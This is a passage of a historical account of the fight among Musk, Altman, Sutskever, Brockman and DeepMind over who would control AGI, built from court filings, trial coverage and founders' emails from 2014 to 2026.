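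Musk made his case most fully in the 2024 complaint. He argued that Google already had a unique store of data from people's searches, emails and books, but that competitors could still hope to beat it by being cleverer or working harder. In his view, a company that owned AGI would have as much cleverness and hard work as its computers could run, so nobody could catch up. He added that Google could keep the technology's design and abilities secret, and that Page took the danger lightly.

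Musk wrote this for a court ten years after the sale, so it is probably tidier than what he thought in 2014. It is a good argument about monopoly, but it applies to anyone who owns AGI alone, not just Google, and in January 2014 Musk was proposing that he and Nosek own DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Musk would rather have seen AI go unbuilt than let someone else build it. That seems too strong, since Musk went on to fund a laboratory that planned to share its work, though his co-founders there later came to fear an "AGI dictatorship" under him.

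The complaint about Page's character has held up worst, because Page stopped running Alphabet in 2019, less than six years after the sale. Control of DeepMind's future passed to Sundar Pichai, with whom Hassabis had already clashed. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai, and according to Sen, staff see this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A company's leaders may soon leave, so trust or distrust of them is a weak reason to sell to it or to oppose a sale. Musk would have had a stronger objection if he had argued that Google could change the terms whenever it liked.

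### The fight over researchers

Unable to take DeepMind from Google, Musk could still compete for the people who might work there. In 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that Google and DeepMind had employed about three-quarters of the world's AI talent before OpenAI was founded. The figure is his own estimate, but others also thought Google was far ahead. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Altman testified in May 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI for that reason.

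Musk wanted Sutskever more than any other researcher. Sutskever was one of the two students who had joined Google with Hinton in the auction. Musk says in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. Sutskever told the same court that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News. OpenAI paid him a salary of $1.9 million and a signing bonus. His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $7 billion, but he could hardly have counted on that in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give him.

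Sutskever committed to OpenAI very late. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its plans, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes. Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word. The announcement went out at half past one that afternoon.

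The next day OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying or offering the people OpenAI had hired or wanted.

| Researcher | Company | Pay in Brockman's email |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | Offer of $250,000 a year, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
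| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | Spoken offer of about $1.25 million a year |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000 a year, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year |
| Several, not named | Apple | $550,000 a year in cash, probably with shares on top |
| OpenAI's founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 a year and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups |

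DeepMind's offer to Schulman is the lowest in the table. It may date from before the December scare, and one offer is not much evidence, but it doesn't fit the idea that DeepMind was vastly outbidding its rival. Facebook and Google's main research group were the competitors offering the most money. DeepMind's great attraction was that many of the best people in the field already worked there.

OpenAI couldn't match the highest offers, so it recruited by appealing to its purpose. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the public announcement was to attract talent, and he drafted a paragraph admitting that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" but hoping that the best researchers would care more about the goal. Altman reported that the new recruits said DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The recruits may well have meant it, and Sutskever certainly gave up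 a great deal of money. But from then on, Musk and Altman had a practical reason to describe Google as the wrong owner of AI, because doing so helped them hire.

In court Musk again blamed the hiring of Sutskever for the end of his friendship with Page, who he said "refused to speak to me ever again". The ethics board meeting is consistent with his account, since both men attended it at SpaceX a month after the speciesism quarrel.

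Critics told Musk early on that a second laboratory could make things worse. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to him that OpenAI's plan to publish its work was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Much like Hassabis, the writer worried that if more laboratories had the same methods, a careless one would be more likely to build something it couldn't control. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment, partly because it helped with recruitment.

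Musk was focused on DeepMind's lead. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Three days later, he replied to Brockman's list of salaries by telling him to offer more. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

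Musk's phrase bears some resemblance to Hassabis's view but distorts it. Hassabis wanted one team of scientists to build AI together, which is different from wanting one machine to govern everyone. Still, a single team that built the first superintelligence might end up with enormous power whether it wanted it or not. It was reasonable to fear this of DeepMind, and equally of any laboratory that beat it.

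Hassabis and Musk agreed in 2012 that AI was dangerous, and they still agreed in 2016. Their agreement made ownership so important to both of them. If the first AGI could decide humanity's future, neither could risk letting someone he distrusted build it, and each had stopped trusting the other. In the February email, Musk wrote about who would win and did not mention any experiment DeepMind should stop or any precaution it had failed to take.

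The following month DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years before most researchers had expected a machine to. Musk had chosen to make OpenAI a nonprofit as the opposite of Google, but within about a year he was wondering whether it could keep up with Google. Some time in 2016 he wrote to a colleague at Neuralink that the nonprofit form might "have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving very fast. longform.social quotes the email in a summary of the 2026 trial, where OpenAI's lawyer used it against him.

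## The OpenAI founders' dispute over who would control AGI, 2015–2018

### Why they started a laboratory

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman argued in an email to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty or so best researchers. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and if the project worked, the researchers would earn as much as they might at a startup. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

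Altman's argument doesn't account for the possibility that people may be able to slow AI down even if nobody can stop it. A second well-funded laboratory would probably speed it up. He also didn't explain why Google would be a bad first owner, perhaps because he knew that Musk already thought so. Hassabis had also hoped for a Manhattan Project, but his was meant to be the only one.

In 2026 Musk gave the jury a different account of OpenAI's origin, tracing it to Page's insult. According to the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page then insulted him. Musk told the jury that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit".

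The dates contradict his account. Tegmark places the quarrel on 18 July 2015, nearly eight weeks after Altman's first email and more than three weeks after Musk replied "Agree on all" to a detailed plan. Altman also suggested the nonprofit. When he sent the legal outline on 20 November, Musk complained that it "doesn't seem optimal" and said an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

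Musk has a partial defence. He and Page had argued about AI many times before the party, and Page may have used the word earlier. Musk also gave up nothing by agreeing to a plan by email. His large funding promise came in November, when he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and wrote that he would cover whatever other donors didn't provide. The quarrel could have made him more willing to pay. Distrust of Page probably explains much of why Musk joined, but Altman had the idea and made the offer before the Napa party.

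Musk's explanation from nearer the time does not mention Page. In April 2016 he wrote to his aide Sam Teller that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman similarly told the jury the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

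*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Altman's plan of 24 June 2015 for the laboratory. He wanted to use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. But he proposed that five people govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

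By November Altman had cut this to a three-person board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would later elect two outsiders. Researchers would need the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. The founders wanted AI to be widely used, but they left the hardest decisions about it to a small, self-appointed group.

### Whether to publish everything

Musk wrote in his draft of OpenAI's launch announcement that the laboratory would "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". In January 2016 a critic warned him that this was dangerous and pointed him to an essay about whether AI should be open, published on Scott Alexander's earlier blog. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument for the other founders within the hour.

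The argument assumes that AI will undergo a "hard takeoff", going from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to react, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both are true, a laboratory that publishes everything gives its methods to people who will skip the extra work that safety requires. Someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could then finish before the careful builders.

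Sutskever didn't dispute this, and it was his reason for wanting OpenAI to share less later on. He thought the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

In March 2016, a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether the best protection against a dangerous AI was to put advanced AI in as many hands as possible. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, arguing for openness on the grounds that many AI systems with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This is plausible if progress is gradual and several laboratories stay level. It fails in a hard takeoff, when a system's abilities grow very quickly, because the first system to take off would have no equals. It also fails wherever attack is easier than defence. For example, a thousand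 responsible laboratories might not be able to contain a disease designed by an irresponsible one. The disagreement depended largely on how fast AI would improve in the last stages of its development, which nobody knew.

The founders didn't entirely hide their plan to publish less. In the same draft for Wired, Brockman wrote that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. But Musk's description of OpenAI in court as an open-source nonprofit is misleading, because he had agreed within a month of the launch that the organization might one day stop sharing its science. Secrecy also made the question of control harder to avoid, because someone has to decide who may use the powerful work that a laboratory withholds, whereas a laboratory that publishes everything gives up most of its power over who uses its work.

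### The cost of computing power

The founders might have put off the question of who would control AGI for years if they hadn't run short of computing power. In September 2016 Altman negotiated a deal under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk said the terms made him "feel nauseous", because OpenAI would have had to promote Microsoft's products. He accepted the deal after Microsoft dropped that condition.

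In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI would need much more computing power. Until recently, a large cluster of computers had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but hadn't made a single large experiment much faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Then researchers learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips, and an experiment a hundred times larger took about as long as a small one used to. Sutskever thought that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. Musk replied the next morning that they should look for the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

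A month later Sutskever said that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million a year to run. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, had around 100,000, so even with 5,000 OpenAI would have had only a twentieth as many. He expected the hardware budget to grow exponentially and thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

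Sutskever also wanted to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. This was an awkward aim for a laboratory founded to prevent the concentration of power. He evidently thought OpenAI could influence how AGI arrived only if it was ahead, and that being ahead would require resources that others didn't have.

Donations on this scale seemed unlikely. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should become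 a for-profit company in 2018, making both AI and hardware, and eventually a government project, for which he gave the date as "??".

On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" and that it was time for the next step. The four founders disagreed about who would own the new company and who would run it, but so far as the emails show, none of them was then defending the nonprofit form on principle.

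### What each side wanted

Musk wanted most of the shares, and he wanted to be chief executive and to control the company at the start. According to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*, Altman told the jury that an early figure was 90 per cent, and that Musk later lowered it but always wanted a majority. In a text message of 4 September 2017, Brockman or Zilis (the published versions differ on which) wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about having between 50 and 60 per cent.

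OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives some of Musk's reasons for wanting control. He said that a lack of control had burned him in the past, that he deserved a majority, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. OpenAI published this account as a defendant three months before the trial, so it had an interest in making him look grasping. But it also printed notes of a September 2017 call in which he sounds more idealistic. He wanted the company to be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" and thought it vital not to lose the moral high ground. He said the nonprofit should still exist in some form, and he was considering a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is also legally committed to a public purpose.

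Musk had a reasonable case for the control he asked for. He had supplied most of the money so far, and investors who take most of the risk usually get the most say. He had built two difficult companies, while Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Zilis that they were weak on hardware. A young company trying to catch up with Google might also suffer if its founders had to agree on everything.

Musk's account in 2026 was more modest. He told the jury that the profit-making arm "can't far exceed the nonprofit", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. That is hard to reconcile with a company in which he would have owned more than half the shares.

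Over a weekend in late August, Sutskever and Brockman talked through their position with Zilis, who sent Musk a summary. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. If he spent less time, they wanted him to have less control, because they feared he wouldn't know enough to make good decisions. They also wondered whether everyone else together might be able to overrule him in an extreme case. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. The agreement had to guarantee that power would spread after the initial period, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

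Musk replied "This is very annoying" seven minutes after Zilis sent the summary. He told her to encourage them to start a company and said he had had enough. But the negotiations continued, and on 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

Altman says he had two objections to Musk controlling OpenAI. Musk told the others that his control would be temporary but, according to Arab News, wouldn't commit in writing to any contract that denied him long-term control. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman did not believe the spoken assurance. Altman was also alarmed by Musk's answer when the others asked what would happen to the company if he died. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk saying that he hadn't thought about it much but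 that maybe he should pass control to his children.

This is a defendant's memory of a conversation nearly nine years earlier, and Musk may have been thinking aloud. But the others had asked a practical question, because unless the founders wrote some other rule, a majority stake held by Musk in the company that owned AGI would pass to whoever he named in his will.

According to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said. Henrys adds that Musk had recently given Teslas to some of the staff, and that Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him.

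### The arithmetic of the board

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever and Brockman on 13 September. The first investors, among whom he would hold an overwhelming majority, could appoint four directors. The ordinary shareholders would elect Sutskever, Brockman and Altman to three more seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted to add other investors and independent members until the board had twelve seats, or sixteen if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

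If the four directors appointed by Musk always voted with him, the shares of the vote would have been as follows.

| Seats on the board | Musk's four | The other founders' three | Everyone else | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 6 of 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 42% | 11 of 12 |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 56% | 15 of 16 |

Musk's offer was fairly generous in how it divided board votes. He would have lost his majority when the first new director joined, because he would then have held four of eight votes. On a board of sixteen, the nine new directors could have outvoted all the founders together. Musk accepted this, writing that if everyone they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose". He called a quarter of the votes his minimum comfort level.

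Musk proposed that appointing or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment. Musk would have had four of the seven, so the board could grow only if he allowed it. If he changed his mind about enlarging it, he could keep his 57 per cent for as long as he liked. His email set no deadline for the board to grow, although Sutskever and Brockman had asked for a guarantee that power would spread after two or three years.

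The rule protected the other founders as well. Musk would have needed two of their three votes to reach six out of seven, so he couldn't have filled the board with friends against their wishes. He may have only wanted to make sure that everyone trusted each new member. He also said he wouldn't fill his four seats immediately, which would have left him outnumbered at first, though he could have filled them whenever he wanted. He thought the details would hardly matter because, in his experience, directors were reasonable and a single vote almost never decided the outcome.

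That is probably true of most companies most of the time, but the founders believed this one might build the most powerful technology in history. If they were right, its directors were more likely than most to face a decision on which reasonable people would refuse to yield. Musk's plan would have spread power if he still wanted to, but it would also have let him change his mind and keep it.

### The email of 20 September

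Musk closed his email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". A week later, Sutskever sent him and Altman a long message titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to commit when they realised that they had held back their most important concerns because they feared losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They told Musk they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up shares and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what his control would mean for the world, because it had seemed arrogant to think seriously about succeeding. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they said he had shown them during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he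 was in charge, while also saying he hated being one. They concluded that as the company approached AGI, he would probably choose to keep control, whatever he intended at the time.

Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Researchers can normally restrain an employer by threatening to resign, because the work can't go on without them. If the work produced a machine that could do their jobs, they would lose that leverage when they needed it.

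They also argued that, since all of them feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, it made no sense to create a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could design one that ruled this out. They accused him only of asking for a structure that would permit a dictatorship, not of planning one.

Their evidence about his character was weaker. Many founders insist on controlling a new company without wanting to rule anything else, and Musk had offered, at least in principle, to become a minority on the board. They also did not describe the alternative structure they had in mind. But the rules for adding directors support their worry, because those rules let Musk decide when his control would end.

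Sutskever and Brockman then turned to Altman. They credited him with holding firm on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it, and they thought the nonprofit had worked because he and Musk balanced each other. But they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, because "we don't understand your cost function". A cost function is the quantity a machine learning system is trained to minimize, so they meant that they couldn't tell what he really wanted. He too wanted to be chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals.

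They also criticised themselves, admitting that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. They asked for all four to meet that day.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay, saying that otherwise he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within an hour he added that he wasn't pressing them to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer available.

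Musk did not respond to the argument about control, but his complaint about money was reasonable. He had made large donations to a nonprofit and received no shares, and two of the people he was paying had just told him they were uneasy about the company meant to replace it. Brockman's private notes from that month, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest Musk was right to wonder about the others' financial motives.

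Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" but did not answer the questions about his motives. He was more candid with Zilis, who told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. She said he was going to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Altman later explained clearly in court why he had opposed giving Musk control, but those reasons don't explain why he wanted to be chief executive himself.

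### The Tesla proposal

By 22 September everyone had agreed to keep the nonprofit, which left them with their original problem of raising enough money. Sutskever and Brockman thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Neither amount was close to the billions they expected to need.

In October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Sutskever and Brockman that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board. He also wanted them to promise not to leave for a time and not to recruit one another's staff if they left. They never agreed, partly because Musk would still have been free to start a competitor. The Mendocino Voice reports that he had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he didn't get his way. Reid Hoffman, who had sat with Musk on DeepMind's ethics board, paid salaries and operating costs in the meantime,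 according to OpenAI.

A few weeks later, Musk told the others it was a happy accident that the for-profit company had fallen through, because it could never have raised enough money. He now wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow exponentially.

The others spent the winter looking for another source of money. They considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which they hoped might raise $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk approved of the idea in mid-January 2018. Some of the laboratory's safety researchers worried about the offering's unintended effects. By the end of the month Musk had turned against it, saying that everyone involved would lose credibility.

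On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the only ways to avoid this were a major expansion of OpenAI, of AI at Tesla, or perhaps of both.

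Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI. He said that some people were willing to donate and many more were willing to invest. He wrote that OpenAI's greatest asset was the moral high ground, and that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more work into safety. He didn't want OpenAI to join a last-minute race that might destroy the world, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

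Karpathy, whom Musk had asked for his opinion, made the financial case for Tesla that night. He guessed that DeepMind, not counting its computers, cost Google's parent company about half a billion dollars a year, or a fortieth of the company's roughly $20 billion profit in 2016. OpenAI was "burning cash" and, he argued, couldn't compete on that scale. Continuing to publish might even make things worse, because Google could copy OpenAI's ideas and apply them with far more computers. Becoming a business would bring in money, but developing a product would distract from research, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction.

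Karpathy suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He argued that Tesla already had a factory system and cars with computers that were permanently connected to the internet. If OpenAI's researchers helped to make the cars drive themselves, Tesla would sell far more of them and could pay for AI research from the revenue. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk thought that even with Tesla's help, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but "It just isn't zero".

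The comparison with Google's budget was sound, and Karpathy turned out to be right that donations wouldn't be enough. But Google already had its profits, whereas Tesla would get much of the money in his plan only after it had solved self-driving. The plan also didn't address the dispute over control. In their September email, Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to make money for its shareholders and OpenAI had a different purpose. That objection applied even more strongly to merging OpenAI itself into Tesla. Musk was Tesla's chief executive, so the merger would have given him the control over their work that they had just refused him.

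In 2016 Musk had written that OpenAI existed to stop any one company or person from controlling AI. He could have defended putting it under Tesla by arguing that if Google was otherwise certain to win, an imperfect rival was better than none. Altman had made the same argument for a nonprofit in May 2015. Neither version gave people who distrusted the proposed owner a reason to feel reassured.

### Musk's departure

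Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only organisation he believed could raise that much. He said he was leaving because of a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). The conflict was real, since Tesla had already hired Karpathy from OpenAI, but he left out five months of argument over control. Altman testified that the departure improved morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

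Musk didn't cut himself off from OpenAI completely. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director, and suggested a one-line letter of resignation backdated to the day of the meeting. A week later Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI charter and asked whether he had any thoughts. Musk replied, "Sounds fine." The draft committed the laboratory to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power". If a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead.

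## Musk against OpenAI in public, 2019–2026

### The capped-profit company

When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he thought it had no chance against Google. In a December email, he put its chance of being relevant at 0% and added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," according to Tech Emails. OpenAI needed billions of dollars, and in March 2019 it set up a capped-profit company to raise them. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and the nonprofit would keep control.

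In January 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published on FindLaw). Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm on 31 August 2018 and a draft of its announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk replied to neither. On 11 March, after the news came out, he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the for-profit arm.

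OpenAI's lawyers later used this request as proof that Musk knew about the company and didn't object. He certainly knew it existed, but the request doesn't show that he knew how it worked. A donor might well want the public to know that he wasn't making money from his own charity. In his draft, Altman had assured Musk that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge saw no evidence that Altman told Musk that the profit cap was above $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

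Investors had to reach that cap before the nonprofit received a share of what was left. Few companies have ever made that much money, so the cap would have meant nothing for an ordinary business. OpenAI could reply that if AGI came to do most of the world's work, the company's profits could be many times $250 billion, and the surplus would go to the nonprofit. How much the cap protected the public therefore depended on whether OpenAI succeeded on a scale that no company ever had.

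Microsoft became the largest investor, on terms that also had limits.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out | Multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The cap on the 2023 investment was loose, since it rose by 20 per cent a year and would double in just under four years. The 2019 agreement also gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source the model.

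In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk's departure, Altman told Microsoft about a plan to sell hardware and services for training AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open laboratory so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was reacting to an earlier plan than the one OpenAI carried out, but his doubts are good evidence for Musk's side because he had no quarrel with Altman and Microsoft was about to benefit.

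### "Captured by Microsoft"

Musk criticised OpenAI on Twitter in September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had made his last payment towards OpenAI's rent earlier that month.

According to TechYes' *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026), Musk testified that Altman responded privately at once to reassure him that OpenAI was "staying on mission as a nonprofit". Musk said he began as an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI, then became uncertain, and finally felt sure that its leaders were "looting the nonprofit". On this account, he wrote the 2020 tweet while he was uncertain, although "captured" is a strong word for someone still undecided.

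By October 2022 Musk sounded much more certain. He texted Altman that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's valuation of about $20 billion and wrote, "This is a bait and switch". He said he had provided "almost all the seed, A and B round funding". According to AIChief, which reposted The Verge's court coverage, Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him shares when it set up the capped-profit company, and said it would still be happy to give him some.

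Seed, A and B are early rounds in which investors buy shares in a startup, so Musk was describing his donations as though they had been investments. Altman also treated them that way when he offered Musk shares. Shares could satisfy an early backer who had missed out on the gains, but not a donor who thinks a charity shouldn't produce such gains for anyone. Musk did not take the shares, which fits his later claim that he was defending the charity.

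### The pause letter and xAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in the company. On 17 February Musk tweeted that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", and said this was not what he had intended. Altman had been trying to keep the peace. On 9 February he asked Shivon Zilis, who was still on OpenAI's board, whether he should tweet something nice about Musk, and he later did.

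*The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) contains Altman's private reply to the attack. He told Musk, "you're my hero", and said "it really fucking hurts when you publicly attack openai". He admitted OpenAI had got some things wrong, but thought it had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on course for "unilateral control over AGI". He believed that he and Musk both considered this critical. Musk apologised for being hurtful and added, "but the fate of civilization is at stake." Altman agreed, asked what OpenAI should do differently, and said he couldn't see how attacks on Twitter helped civilisation.

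Altman was judging OpenAI by the founders' 2015 aim of creating a counterweight to Google, and it had done very well at that. Musk was judging it by the means they had chosen, a nonprofit that shared its work, and those had changed almost completely. Altman's question about what to do differently was fair, and Musk did not answer it in the published exchange.

Musk incorporated a competitor, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Six days later, he tweeted that he was confused about how a nonprofit he had given about $100 million had become a $30 billion for-profit company. The court later put his donations at about $38 million. On 22 March, Musk and other signatories of an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree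 on safety rules that outside experts could check, and they wanted governments to force a pause if the laboratories refused.

Altman told the podcaster Kara Swisher that month that Musk was a jerk but really did care about what AI would do to humanity. In April he told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply because there was no agreed measure of power. But if OpenAI had no plans to train a larger model soon, agreeing to a short pause would have required little change to its plans.

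No laboratory paused because of the letter, and Musk announced xAI publicly in July. He had already described its purpose to Tucker Carlson in April. He wanted an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe, and he thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of it. This was a safety proposal as well as a business plan, but an AI would also have to care about people's welfare, which doesn't follow from curiosity. Scientists find mice interesting and still sometimes harm them. Signing the letter while founding xAI could have been hypocrisy, or xAI could have been Musk's second choice after the call for a pause failed.

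### A stolen charity or a jealous competitor

Musk's case is easiest to understand as a donor's complaint. He gave money to a nonprofit that promised in its founding certificate that its technology would benefit the public and that it would not exist for anyone's private gain. The nonprofit used the money to hire researchers and build its reputation, then moved the researchers and their work into a company whose investors could make billions. If a food bank used donations to build a kitchen and then gave the kitchen to a restaurant chain, its donors would feel cheated, even if the chain still gave some meals to the poor.

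Brockman's private notes are Musk's best evidence that the founders knew they were doing something wrong. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". In September of that year, Altman and Brockman had told Musk or Zilis that they wanted to keep the nonprofit.

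OpenAI replied by publishing more of the notes. At the time of the notes, Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and Brockman wrote that if they did so and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI reads this as Brockman refusing to make a promise he might break. That is the more natural reading of the sentence, and the founders never accepted Musk's terms. But that reading explains less well the line about not being honest "in the end" and the warmer assurances they had already given.

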